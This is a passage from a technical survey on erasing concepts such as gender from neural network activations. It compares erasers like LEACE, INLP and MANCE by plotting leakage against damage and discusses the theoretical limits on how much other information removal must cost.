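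| Version | Directions kept | Gender accuracy | Leakage | Profession accuracy | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 768 | 99.4% | 45.9 | 80.0% | 0 |
| Standard | 600 | 95.6% | 42.1 | 79.1% | 0.9 |
| Cascaded | 750 | 97.1% | 43.6 | 79.1% | 0.9 |
| Standard | 300 | 88.9% | 35.4 | 77.9% | 2.1 |
| Cascaded | 650 | 90.6% | 37.1 | 77.6% | 2.4 |
| Standard | 150 | 82.1% | 28.6 | 75.5% | 4.5 |
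| Cascaded | 500 | 79.7% | 26.2 | 75.5% | 4.5 |
| Cascaded | 250 | 59.7% | 6.2 | 70.1% | 9.9 |
| Standard | 50 | 69.0% | 15.5 | 67.9% | 12.1 |
| Cascaded | 150 | 55.9% | 2.4 | 65.5% | 14.5 |
| Cascaded | 50 | 54.1% | 0.6 | 54.1% | 25.9 |
| Standard | 10 | 58.8% | 5.3 | 53.4% | 26.6 |

Varying the number of directions is useful for generating edits, but comparing methods at the same number is misleading. Saillenfest and Lemberger note that the cascaded version makes gender harder to recover at any given number of directions. With 600 directions, its leakage is 32.8 points, compared with 42.1 for the standard version, but its damage is also higher, at 3.3 points instead of 0.9. The standard version has nearly the same leakage and damage, 32.2 and 3.2 points, with 200 directions.

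At equal damage, the standard version is as good as the cascaded version or slightly better up to about 3 points of damage, and the cascaded version leaks less from about 4 points. The cascaded version with 500 directions dominates the standard version with 150. The frontier of the combined family therefore consists of weak edits from the standard version and strong edits from the cascaded version.

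A measured curve therefore shows only what one family of edits achieved. Adding edits to the family can reveal that some of the old ones were dominated, but it cannot remove any option, so the true frontier over all possible edits is at least as good as the measured one if the measures stay the same. In the invented example, adding an edit G with damage 2 and leakage 3 would remove D and E from the frontier and leave A, B and F on it. The measures must stay the same because a stronger probe may find leakage that the first one missed, which would make the measured edits look worse.

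The same sweep shows that dominance can depend on how leakage is measured. FaRM, an earlier nonlinear eraser that Saillenfest and Lemberger reimplemented, had leakage of 5.3 points and damage of 24.4. Cascaded LEOPARD with 150 directions had less of both. But if leakage is measured by description length, where a longer code counts as better erasure, FaRM does better, with 237 kilobits to LEOPARD's 192, so neither dominates the other.

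That second comparison is questionable. Both codes for the 100,000 gender labels are far longer than the roughly 100 kilobits needed to send the labels without any activations, so the probe saved nothing in either case. The difference in length probably reflects how confident the probe was when it was wrong more than how much gender information remained.

### Comparing a sweep with random edits

Razdan and Balamurugan varied the number of directions that INLP removes and compared the results with those of LEACE and random projections. They instructed three language models to show each of seven traits, such as flattering the user or inventing facts, or its opposite, and averaged the activations over each response. This gave 200 averaged activations for each model and trait. In each of five rounds, they used 120 to fit the eraser, 40 to train the probe and 40 to test it.

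The edit error measures damage as the squared distance between the edited and original activations, divided by the squared distance of the original activations from their mean. Replacing every activation with the mean gives an error of 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on the two classes, and chance is 0.5.

| Edit | Directions removed | Edit error | Probe's balanced accuracy |
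|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.893 |
| LEACE | 1 | 0.079 | 0.663 |
| INLP | 1 | 0.079 | 0.829 |
| INLP | 8 | 0.250 | 0.724 |
| INLP | 16 | 0.442 | 0.681 |
| INLP | 20 | 0.551 | 0.669 |
| Random | 1 | 0.021 | 0.893 |
| Random | 20 | 0.439 | 0.891 |

LEACE dominates INLP at every number of directions tested. INLP comes closest on leakage with 20 directions, where it leaves almost the same accuracy as LEACE but has seven times the edit error. LEACE does better partly because it is designed to minimise squared distance. Showing that INLP also destroys more useful information would require measuring the effect on a control concept or the model's own output.

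The random projections show that deleting directions does not in itself make a trait hard to predict. With 20 directions removed, balanced accuracy was 0.222 lower after INLP than after the random control (95% interval 0.207 to 0.238). After LEACE, it was 0.231 lower than after the one-direction control (95% interval 0.214 to 0.247). Razdan and Balamurugan computed these intervals by resampling whole questions, because activations from the same question are not independent.

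The controls match the number of removed directions but not the size of the edit. A random direction typically carries less of the variation in the activations, so LEACE had nearly four times the edit error of its control. Comparing different rows of the table mostly solves this problem. Removing 20 random directions caused over five times the edit error of LEACE and barely affected the probe. INLP with 16 directions had almost the same edit error as removing 20 random directions, but accuracy was 0.681 with INLP and 0.891 with the random directions. The choice of directions therefore explains the drop in accuracy far better than the size of the edit does.

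### Recording every round

Akbari and colleagues measured Obliviator's leakage and control accuracy after every iteration, and continued until the probes' accuracy was close to the majority-class rate. At each point they trained several kinds of nonlinear probe and counted the highest accuracy as leakage. They repeated this in five independent runs. Chance fluctuations raise the highest of several scores, so the measured leakage is more likely to be slightly too high than too low.

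Obliviator was run both with and without labels for the control concept, which here is each person's profession. With labels, profession enters the loss, so the eraser is trained on the same concept that is later used to measure its damage. The resulting curve shows how well gender can be removed when profession is the only information the eraser is meant to preserve. It is weaker evidence about how much unlabelled information survives. If a plot also includes curves from erasers trained without profession labels, it should make the difference clear.

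Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE in too many settings to present a full curve for each. They removed three target concepts from 13 language models, for a total of 39 text settings, all at the middle layer. They also removed each of 40 attributes from an image model's activations of celebrity photographs, once with the five most strongly correlated attributes as control concepts and once with the five least correlated.

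One study summarised each curve at damage budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 10 points, where damage is the loss in control accuracy and any improvement counts as zero. For iterative erasers, it scored every step and reported the one within the budget whose leakage was closest to zero. One-shot erasers such as LEACE make only one edit, which either meets the budget or does not.

### Averaging only over settings within the budget

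Some erasers have no step that meets a given budget in a given setting. Avitan and colleagues leave such settings out of the eraser's average leakage and report its coverage, the number of settings in which at least one step meets the budget. They warn readers to consider the two numbers together.

Average leakage can be misleading on its own. Suppose, as an invented example, that an easy setting and a hard one each have an original leakage of 40 points. Eraser X reduces leakage to 0 in the easy setting but exceeds the budget in the hard one. Eraser Y meets the budget in both, with leakages of 2 and 6. X looks better, with an average leakage of 0 compared with 4 for Y, because its average excludes the hard setting, where it exceeded the budget.

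This effect is visible in the text results for a version of MANCE that can move activations in any direction, instead of keeping them close to natural activations. Its average leakage rose from 5.7 points with a budget of 1 to 9.8 points with a budget of 3. In any single setting, a looser budget cannot move the best leakage further from zero, because every edit allowed before is still allowed. The average rose because coverage grew from 20 settings to 30, and the ten new settings must have averaged roughly 18 points or more.

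The comparison with Obliviator on photographs is more lopsided. With strongly correlated control concepts and a budget of 1 point, Obliviator met the budget for 2 of the 40 attributes, while the full version of MANCE, which adds two preliminary linear steps, met it for 19. Obliviator's average leakage in that condition therefore covers only two attributes, which happened to be easy.

On the text settings, Avitan and colleagues report two inconsistent results for Obliviator with the same 1-point budget. Average leakage is 0.0 points with 13 settings covered and 4.3 points with all 39 covered. The difference shows how much the average depends on which settings it includes.

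Always counting the unedited activations as an available edit would avoid the problem. They have zero damage, so they fit any budget, and an eraser that fails in a setting would score the original leakage there. In the example above, X would then average 20 points, compared with 4 for Y. Avitan and colleagues do something similar in their charts of individual attributes, where a hatched bar at the original probe accuracy marks each missing edit, but they don't do this in their averages. Another option is to average over only the settings that every eraser covers, although this discards the hardest cases.

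### Choosing the step on test data

Avitan and colleagues describe fitting the eraser on training data, measuring the leakage and damage of every step on the test data, and using those scores to choose which step to report. They use the validation data only to decide when to stop training the probes. They therefore choose the step and compute its final score on the same test examples.

Choosing a step by its test results and then reporting those same results makes them too favourable. Each text setting has 2,400 test examples, so an accuracy near 55% has a standard error of about 1 point. If ten steps all have a true leakage of 1 point, their measured values will scatter around 1, and the value closest to zero will tend to be less than 1. Similarly, a step whose true damage is slightly over the budget may fall within it by chance. For photographs, the budget applies to the average accuracy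 for five attributes on 300 test images, so a 1-point budget allows a net loss of only 15 correct predictions out of 1,500.

The bias favours erasers with many steps to choose from, such as MANCE, which runs for 60 rounds, over those with only one, such as LEACE. All steps use the same test examples, so their errors are partly correlated, which limits the bias. The bias is also far too small to explain large differences, such as the one between average leakage of 18.6 points for LEACE and 0.0 for the full version of MANCE on the text settings at a budget of 3. But it could easily affect how many settings count as fully erased, since Avitan and colleagues define this as leakage within 0.5 points of zero, which is about half a standard error.

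The text settings also have 2,400 validation examples each. Choosing the step on these examples and then scoring it once on the test data would remove most of the bias without new data.

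## What the shape of the curve shows

The shape of a frontier shows how much more damage comes with each further reduction in leakage. If the horizontal axis shows damage and the vertical axis shows leakage, lower is better on both. The unedited activations lie at the top of the vertical axis, an edit that removes the concept completely lies on the horizontal axis, and an ideal edit would lie at the origin.

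### Four shapes and the edits they favour

The table gives an invented example of each shape. The entries are points of damage.

| Shape | Half the leakage removed | 90% removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-shaped | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Convex | 0.6 | 6.6 | 10 |
| Straight | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Concave | 8.4 | 9.7 | 10 |

If the frontier is L-shaped, an edit can remove the concept fully while losing almost no other information. The edit at the corner of the L is then the best choice for almost everyone who wants less leakage, so they could all use a single published eraser.

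On a convex frontier, the last part of the removal does the most damage. Partial edits are worth making because removing half the leakage does only a small fraction of the damage of removing all of it. How much to remove depends on what the activations are for, so a single eraser can't suit every use. Someone who shares medical data may accept the 3.4 points lost in the last tenth of the removal in this example, while someone who only wants a somewhat fairer classifier probably would not.

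When the frontier is straight, each point of leakage removed causes the same amount of damage. People who weigh leakage against damage at a fixed rate should therefore remove either all of the concept or none of it. Partial edits are useful mainly to people who have a fixed limit on how much damage they can accept.

On a concave frontier, the first reductions in leakage do the most damage. In the example, halving the leakage does 84% of the damage of full removal, and removing the other half adds only 1.6 points. No fixed weight on leakage makes a partial edit the best choice, for the same reason that no weight selected edit E in the earlier six-edit example. A partial edit makes sense only if full removal would exceed the limit on damage.

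Measured curves are less regular than these. Saillenfest and Lemberger's cascaded eraser produced a broadly convex curve on the biographies. As gender leakage fell from 45.9 to 26.2 points, profession accuracy dropped by 0.23 points for each point of leakage removed. The drop per point was 0.27 between 26.2 and 6.2 points of leakage, 1.2 between 6.2 and 2.4, and 6.3 between 2.4 and 0.6. The last step accounts for 4% of the leakage removed and 44% of the accuracy lost.

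### Curves that cross

If one curve lies below another everywhere, its eraser is better at every damage budget. When the curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget. Avitan and colleagues report that the curves cross for two versions of MANCE on their 39 text settings. MANCE+ applies LEACE before the iterative edits begin, and MANCE++ also removes two directions along which the spread of the activations differs most between the classes.

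| Damage budget | MANCE+: average leakage | MANCE++: average leakage | MANCE+: settings at chance | MANCE++: settings at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.4 | 1.6 | 23 | 19 |
| 3 points | 1.0 | 0.0 | 25 | 32 |

The averages cover different settings, so alone they are weak evidence of a crossing. But the counts cross too, and they don't have this problem because a setting in which an eraser exceeds the budget doesn't count as a success. The crossing probably occurs because the additional step of MANCE++ uses up part of the budget before the iterations start. LEACE alone stayed within 1 point of damage in 38 settings, but LEACE followed by the additional step did so in only 30. With a budget of 3 points, the combination stayed within budget in 38 settings.

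MANCE+ would look better in a study that tested only the 1-point budget, and MANCE++ would look better in one that tested only the 3-point budget. Comparing the areas under the curves would not show which method is better, because the area depends on the range of budgets and the units of both axes, and two crossing curves can have the same area.

### How the units change the shape

The same series of edits can produce a straight, concave or convex curve depending on how researchers measure it. A model with two directions shows this. Let v be a unit vector for the target concept and u a unit vector for a control concept, with inner product u·v = ρ. The edit

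x − λ(v·x)v, or in matrix form (I − λvvᵀ)x,

removes a fraction λ of the activation's component along v. Applied to v itself, it leaves (1 − λ)v. Applied to u, it leaves u − λρv, whose squared length is

1 − 2λρ² + λ²ρ² = 1 − ρ²(1 − (1 − λ)²)

A vector's energy is its squared length. Removal at strength λ takes away a fraction ρ²(1 − (1 − λ)²) of u's energy and leaves a fraction (1 − λ)² of v's. At full strength (λ = 1), u loses a fraction ρ² of its energy. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) derive this full-strength case in *Hidden, Not Deleted* and warn that it describes vector length, not the error of later predictions.

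| Strength λ | Amplitude left in v | Energy left in v | Energy lost from u, ρ = 0 | Energy lost from u, ρ = 0.5 | Energy lost from u, ρ = 0.9 | Squared distance v moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.563 | 0 | 0.109 | 0.354 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.608 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.759 | 0.563 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1 |

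If damage is the energy lost from u, the shape of its curve against leakage depends on how leakage is measured. When leakage is the energy E left in v, damage equals ρ²(1 − E), which is a straight line. When leakage is the amplitude a = 1 − λ left in v, damage equals ρ²(1 − a²), which is concave. Measured by amplitude, a half-strength edit (λ = 1/2) removes half of the target concept but does three quarters of the damage that full removal would do.

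If damage is the squared distance that v moves, it equals λ², or (1 − a)². The curve of damage against remaining amplitude is then convex, and the half-strength edit does only a quarter of the full damage. Since the five edits are the same as before, whether a partial edit looks worthwhile depends entirely on the units.

In this model, the entanglement between the two concepts affects how much damage full removal does, but not the shape of the curve. Full removal takes 25% of u's energy when ρ = 0.5 and 81% when ρ = 0.9, but the two curves are identical once each is divided by its final damage. At ρ = 0 there is no trade-off, because the full edit removes more of the concept than any weaker edit without damaging u.

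Measuring leakage with a retrained probe gives another shape, because the probe can undo any partial shrinking of v. If no other direction carries the concept, leakage drops only at λ = 1, so the unedited activations and the full edit are the only points on the frontier, provided ρ is not zero. The remaining amplitude or energy matters when the activations are read by something that cannot adapt to the edit, such as the later layers of the network, or when noise could drown out a weak signal.

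The choice between accuracy and bits has a similar effect. Suppose a concept has two equally common values, and three edits do 0, 5 and 10 points of damage and leave a probe with accuracies of 100%, 75% and 50%. Plotted in accuracy, the curve is a straight line. If the probe is wrong equally often about both values, its predictions carry 1, 0.19 and 0 bits about the concept. Plotted in bits, the curve is strongly convex, and the middle edit appears to remove 81% of the concept with half the damage of the third.

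Changing the scale of an axis can change the frontier's curvature. It doesn't change which edits dominate others, as long as the edits stay in the same order, so frontier membership is a more reliable result than curvature. An exact L-shape also survives such a change, because an edit with no damage and no leakage still has none on the new scale.

### Choosing between two edits at random

Randomising can fill in a concave stretch of the frontier, as the earlier mixture of edits D and F did. Take any two edits, T₀ and T₁. For each text, toss a weighted coin, apply T₁ with probability q and T₀ otherwise, and record the result S of the toss next to the edited activation Z. If leakage is the mutual information between the target concept A and everything the probe receives, it equals

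I(A; Z, S) = I(A; S) + I(A; Z | S) = 0 + (1 − q) · I(A; T₀(x)) + q · I(A; T₁(x))

The information kept about the control concept averages in the same way. The mixture therefore lies on the straight line between the two edits, and changing q moves it along that line. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of randomisation to prove that the attainable combinations of task information and protected information form a convex region. The frontier of such a region can be straight or convex, but it can't bulge away from the origin.

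The argument has three conditions. The first is that the toss must be independent of the text. If T₀ were used mainly for biographies of women and T₁ for those of men, the record of the toss would reveal gender, and I(A; S) would no longer be zero.

Both probes also need the result of the toss as an input. Without it, a probe may not be able to determine which edit produced a given vector. That can lower leakage, but it can also lower the measured accuracy on the control concept, so the mixture may fall on either side of the line. A classifier that isn't retrained doesn't need the result, because its accuracy on the mixture is the average of its accuracies on the two edits either way.

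Finally, when different texts receive different edits, the overall score has to equal the average of the edits' scores, weighted by the share of texts that received each edit. Accuracy, cross-entropy and squared distance meet this condition. AUROC generally doesn't when one ranking covers all the texts, because it then also compares texts that received different edits. Canby and colleagues' reliability score doesn't either, because it is a harmonic mean.

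An average can also be the wrong thing to optimize. Fully removing the concept from half of the people's activations and leaving the other half unedited halves the average leakage, but gives the second half no protection. Someone who has promised privacy to each person would have to use the same partial edit for everyone, even if the mixture looks better on the plot.

Information theorists study a similar curve called the privacy funnel. Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, define it as the least information about a sensitive attribute that a randomised function of the data can leak while keeping at least r bits of information about the data. They note that this curve is the lower boundary of a convex set. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) states that leakage per bit kept never falls as more bits are kept. Convexity also extends beyond mutual information.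 Hsu, Asoodeh and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing Bottleneck Problems*, use the same kind of convex set for f-information, a family of dependence measures built from different convex functions.

The privacy funnel counts any loss of information about the data as damage, including loss of the sensitive attribute itself, and this changes the shape of the frontier. Suppose the data consist of a person's gender and occupation, modelled as two independent fair coin flips. Keeping only the occupation preserves one of the two bits and leaks nothing about gender. Asoodeh and Calmon point out that when the data can take more than two values, it is common to be able to retain some information with zero leakage. In this example, the frontier is a straight line from no damage to one bit of damage, because removing the gender bit counts as losing one bit. If damage is measured on occupation alone,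 the same edit causes no damage and the frontier is L-shaped.

### Why fixed edits can have a concave frontier

Most erasers are deterministic, meaning they always map the same activation to the same edited activation. The curve is then no longer guaranteed to be convex. Suppose an activation records only a person's occupation (surgeon or nurse) and gender (woman or man). Half the people are surgeons and half are women, but 90% of the surgeons are men and 90% of the nurses are women.

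The only choice in designing a deterministic eraser is which of the four combinations to make indistinguishable. There are 15 ways to group them, and most are dominated. The table lists the groupings on the frontier. Damage is the information lost about occupation, and the last column shows how much a random choice between the first and last rows would leak at the same damage.

| What the edited activation reveals | Damage (bits) | Leakage (bits) | Leakage with a coin toss |
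|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation only | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Female surgeon, male nurse, or neither | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.053 |
| Female surgeon or not | 0.948 | 0.052 | 0.028 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No deterministic edit on the frontier has a damage between 0 and 0.9 bits. The two edits in the middle rows are Pareto-optimal among deterministic edits, but both lie above the straight line between the first and last rows. The coin toss performs better than both and can also achieve damages between 0 and 0.9 bits.

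Tegmark and Wu (2019), in *Pareto-optimal data compression for binary classification tasks*, found similar gaps in a related problem. They sort data such as pictures of cats and dogs into a small number of groups, so that recording an item's group takes few bits but preserves as much information as possible about its class. If we plot stored bits against lost class information, so that less is better on both axes, their frontiers consist of outward bulges that meet at corners. (Their plots are flipped so that up and right is better, so the stretches they call convex are concave here.) Each corner is the best grouping with a particular number of groups.

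The corners arise because a new group adds little class information per bit while it is small. If it contains a small share ε of the data, storing the group number takes roughly ε · log₂(1/ε) additional bits, while the gain in class information is only proportional to ε. The gain per additional bit is therefore lower for smaller groups, so the frontier starts out flat after each corner and steepens as the new group grows.

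*Pareto-optimal clustering with the primal deterministic information bottleneck* (Tan, Tegmark and Chuang, 2022) studies how to group data that take a finite number of values, such as the letters of the English alphabet. Almost all of the frontier was concave in the orientation used here. Optimizing a weighted sum therefore misses many Pareto-optimal groupings, just as it missed edit E. Most points on the straight lines between the groupings it does find do not correspond to any deterministic grouping.

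Tan and colleagues argue that prominent corners are often the best choice, because the groupings there tend to be less sensitive to changes in the input. They also note that some Pareto-optimal groupings can be reached only through suboptimal ones. Iterative erasers might therefore miss parts of the frontier if they accept only the best edit in each round.

Neither study removes a concept, and real activations have far more than four possible values, so their frontiers may have much smaller gaps. If one entry of an activation is unrelated to both the target and the control concept, a deterministic eraser can use that entry's value in place of a coin flip to choose between two edits. But an eraser that removes whole directions from a fixed list has a limited number of options, so its measured curve can have corners that a wider range of edits would smooth out.

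### When an L-shape is misleading

Weak probes, few control concepts and saturated accuracy can each produce an L-shaped frontier even when the target concept is still present or the edit has substantially damaged other information. The shape alone therefore doesn't show that the network stores the target concept separately from everything else.

LEACE is the simplest example of the first problem. On its fitting data, a plot with a linear probe would show leakage falling to zero with almost no damage. This L-shape shows that the linear signal is easy to remove, but a nonlinear probe may still recover the concept. In the text settings of Avitan and colleagues where LEACE caused no more than 1 point of damage, a nonlinear probe recovered the target concept with an average accuracy 18.3 points above chance.

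Samanta and colleagues report a more extreme case in a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They first trained the network to stop reporting one feature, then trained it only on reconstructing the other 15. The target feature's contribution to the compressed vector shrank to about a hundredth of its original length, and a linear probe's AUROC for detecting the feature fell from 0.867 to 0.508. The reconstruction error for the other features also fell, from 0.0228 to 0.0152, so by these measures the network removed the target feature without losing information about the rest.

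A more flexible probe made of decision trees still detected the feature, with an AUROC of 0.718, down from 0.931 before suppression. When Samanta and colleagues added a little noise to the compressed vectors, the AUROC fell to 0.506. Whether the remaining signal counts as leakage therefore depends on who receives the vectors and how precisely they are stored. The experiment changed the network's weights instead of editing its activations, but judging removal with a weak probe poses the same problem.

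The choice of control concepts can have just as large an effect. On the celebrity photographs, MANCE++ stayed within a 1-point damage budget for only 19 of the 40 target attributes when the controls were strongly correlated with the target, but for 39 when they were weakly correlated. For the target "male", for example, the strongly correlated controls included lipstick and heavy makeup. A study that used only weakly correlated controls would have found that removal did little damage for almost every attribute.

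Saturation is harder to notice because it can hide damage even to a control concept that the study measures. Suppose the activations of two equally common professions follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 8 apart. The best probe is right 99.997% of the time. An edit that halves the distance between the means removes half the signal but lowers accuracy by only 2.3 points, to 97.7%. Halving the distance again lowers accuracy by another 13.6 points. The plot would show little damage until late, although the edit had weakened the control concept from the start. The loss would show up earlier if the study used a control task with an original accuracy well below 100%, or added noise to the activations before training the control probe.

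A frontier without an L-shape doesn't prove that the concepts are inseparable, either. When Akbari and colleagues removed race from BERT's activations for tweets, the activations kept almost all their sentiment information if the eraser was given sentiment labels and BERT was fine-tuned for the sentiment task. Without either, the trade-off was more noticeable. In another experiment on the same dataset, they varied how often each dialect occurred among happy and sad tweets, and the trade-off worsened as the imbalance grew.

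The trade-off also differs between models. On the biographies, an eraser that used profession labels removed gender from the activations of DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, a larger language model than BERT, with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. This was a clear improvement over the result for BERT. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link between gender and profession in the world.

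## Why removal can cost other information

Removing a concept can damage other information for three reasons. First, the concept may be correlated with others in the data, as when a person's profession partly predicts their gender. Second, the concepts' directions may overlap in the activations, even if the concepts are unrelated. Third, the eraser may be too crude, or fitted on too few examples, to remove only what is necessary. Better models and erasers can help with overlap and poor fitting, but correlations in the data still limit how much other information can be preserved when a concept is completely removed.

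### The limit set by correlated data

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of women and men, all of them surgeons or nurses. The share who are surgeons, called the base rate, is 80% for men and 20% for women. An edit then makes the activations independent of gender. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove that if a classifier predicts profession from the edited activations, its error rates for women and men must add up to at least the difference in base rates, which is 0.6 here.

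The proof is short. Edited activations have the same distribution for women and men, so the classifier labels the same share q of each group as surgeons. Since 80% of the men are surgeons, it must be wrong about at least |0.8 − q| of them. It must likewise be wrong about at least |q − 0.2| of the women. Therefore

error(men) + error(women) ≥ |0.8 − q| + |q − 0.2| ≥ 0.6

The groups are equally large, so the average error is at least 0.3 and accuracy cannot exceed 70%. Some edits reach this limit. For example, an edit could output a single bit that marks 50 of the surgeons among every 100 men, and all 20 surgeons and 30 of the nurses among every 100 women. Predicting "surgeon" for everyone marked and "nurse" for everyone else is wrong for 30% of each group.

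Allowing some leakage raises the limit. Suppose the best possible probe predicts gender from the edited activations with accuracy 0.5 + L. The classifier's output is a clue to gender, so the shares of women and men that it labels as surgeons can differ by at most 2L. The two error rates add up to at least 0.6 − 2L, so accuracy is at most 0.7 + L. At L = 0.3, perfect classification becomes possible, because profession alone predicts gender with 80% accuracy. Choosing at random between the edits at L = 0 and L = 0.3, and recording the choice, reaches every point in between, so the best possible frontier for this dataset is a straight line.

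The bound gives both groups equal weight, so overall accuracy can remain high if one group is small. In the chest radiographs that He and colleagues studied, 88% of the images with a chest tube and 11% of those without one show a collapsed lung, a gap of 77 points. After complete removal, a classifier could in principle make no mistakes on images without a tube and be wrong about 77% of those with one. Because only 7.4% of the images show a tube, its overall accuracy would still be about 94%.

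### Linear guardedness and the cost to linear classifiers

The bound assumes complete independence, which LEACE does not provide. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and the second is 1 for women and −1 for men. In the dataset above, LEACE changes an activation (a, b) to (a + 0.6b, 0).

| Biography | Share of people | Activation | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
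| Surgeon, woman | 10% | (1, 1) | (1.6, 0) |
| Surgeon, man | 40% | (1, −1) | (0.4, 0) |
| Nurse, woman | 40% | (−1, 1) | (−0.4, 0) |
| Nurse, man | 10% | (−1, −1) | (−1.6, 0) |

The average for women is 0.2 · 1.6 + 0.8 · (−0.4) = 0, and the average for men is also 0, so the edited activations linearly guard gender, but the sign of the first entry still identifies every surgeon. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the activations still depend on gender. The four values remain distinct, so a nonlinear probe could recover gender perfectly.

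The damage would appear if the activations were noisy, because a linear classifier would then confuse male surgeons with female nurses more often. They make up 80% of the people, and were 2 apart in the first entry but are now only 0.8 apart. Female surgeons and male nurses are now 3.2 apart, but there are far fewer of them. He et al. derive the general rule that, if a linear score separates the task classes equally well in both groups, guardedness multiplies the separation by 1 − β for pairs that follow the correlation and by 1 + β for pairs that go against it, where β is the size of the gap in base rates.

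On the radiographs, the linear probe for the diagnosis lost AUROC after LEACE, and 73% of that loss came from comparisons between an image with a tube and one without. The rule overestimated the loss from these comparisons, at 0.153 instead of about 0.128, because the class means were not exactly equal on new patients. Before LEACE, the probe detected collapsed lungs better in patients with a tube than in those without, but the edit reversed this.

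He and colleagues also prove that no eraser can avoid this conflict. If the target and the task are correlated and the edited activations linearly guard the target, any linear score whose average differs between the task classes must also have different averages for the two target groups within at least one task class. In the example, the score separates surgeons from nurses, but female surgeons score 1.6 and male surgeons 0.4.

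### How much a perfect edit can keep

Researchers may not know in advance which task to protect. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates how much information of any kind an edit can keep while removing a concept completely. The calculation assumes that activations have a finite number of possible values, that the concept has fewer, and that no activation value occurs in two concept groups. The edit uses only the activation, not the concept label.

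Let X be the activation, A the concept and Z the edited activation. H(X|A) is the number of bits needed on average to specify the activation once the concept is known. If Z carries no information about A, then

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X|A) = I(Z; X|A) ≤ H(X|A)

Under these assumptions, the activation X determines the concept A, so H(X|A) equals H(X) − H(A). At best, the edit loses only the bits that specify the concept.

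An edit reaches this limit if Z and A together determine X. Chowdhury and colleagues show how to do this when the groups' activations have the same probabilities, possibly in a different order. Suppose women have activations x₁ and x₂ with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and men have x₃ and x₄ with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The edit can map x₁ and x₄ to one output and x₂ and x₃ to another. Both groups then produce the first output 70% of the time.

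If the lists differ, Chowdhury and colleagues state that no edit can reach the limit. That is true of deterministic edits but not of randomised ones, which they use for such cases. Suppose the probabilities are 1/2 and 1/2 for women and 3/4 and 1/4 for men. The following edit produces outputs z₁, z₂ and z₃ with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in both groups:

- x₁ always becomes z₁, and x₂ becomes z₂ or z₃ with equal probability.
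- x₃ becomes z₁ two thirds of the time and z₂ otherwise, and x₄ always becomes z₃.

The output contains no information about gender, and anyone who knows the gender can recover the original activation from it. With equal numbers of women and men, the edit keeps 0.91 bits, the maximum possible, and needs three output values to do so. If the edit had to reproduce the probabilities of one of the two groups, as it often does in the work of Chowdhury and colleagues, it could keep at most 0.66 bits.

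Reaching the limit also doesn't guarantee that a particular control concept survives. Suppose female surgeons, male surgeons, female nurses and male nurses are equally common. An edit could give female surgeons and male nurses one output, and female nurses and male surgeons another. This would remove gender completely and keep one bit, the maximum, but that bit would contain no information about profession. Giving all surgeons one output and all nurses another would also remove gender and keep one bit, but would preserve profession.

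The method also requires knowing the distribution of activations in each group. On simulated data with matching distributions, Chowdhury and colleagues reached the limit. For word vectors and OpenAI text embeddings, they had to estimate the distributions from samples. On these embeddings, their edits leaked less about the concept than those of earlier nonlinear erasers and preserved a similar amount of other information, but there was no known limit to compare them with.

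### Overlapping directions

Two concepts can be unrelated in the data and still share directions in a network. Let u be a unit vector for a control concept and v a unit vector for the target concept, with u·v = ρ. Samanta and colleagues examine what is required for a linear edit P to keep u exactly (Pu = u) and delete v (Pv = 0).

Split u into the part along v, which is ρv, and the perpendicular part w = u − ρv. The length of w is √(1 − ρ²). Since P deletes v,

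Pw = Pu − ρPv = u

The edit therefore stretches a vector of length √(1 − ρ²) to length 1, so the norm of P, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, must be at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). A map that does this to w, deletes v and preserves every vector perpendicular to both u and v has exactly this norm. If ρ is 1 or −1, u and v lie on the same line, and no linear edit can delete one and keep the other.

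The same argument covers inexact edits. If P changes u by at most δ, leaves at most ε of v and has norm at most K, then δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²). The last column below uses this inequality for edits that delete v completely and never lengthen a vector (ε = 0 and K = 1).

| Overlap ρ | Smallest norm that keeps u exactly | Increase in noise variance along w | Smallest change to u without stretching |
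|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1× | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.33× | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 5.3× | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 50× | 0.86 |

Stretching w also stretches any noise in that direction. Orthogonal projection avoids this, but it shortens u to √(1 − ρ²). If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the signal-to-noise ratio is the same after both edits. Stretching helps a later layer that depends on u having its original length, but a retrained probe would do equally well with either edit.

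Samanta and colleagues tested the extreme case, ρ = −1, by placing a target feature B and a control feature A in opposite directions. They used 30 small networks of the kind described earlier, which compress and reconstruct 16 features. In the table, the AUROC measures how well the network's output for B detects B, and the error for A is its mean squared reconstruction error.

| Edit | AUROC for B | Error for A |
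|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Retrain the output layer to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Both edits to the activations destroyed the information about A along with B. Always outputting zero for A would give an error of about 0.041, slightly lower than the error after either edit. Retraining the output layer spared A but left B in the activations. Restoring a single bias in that layer brought the AUROC for B back up to 0.820.

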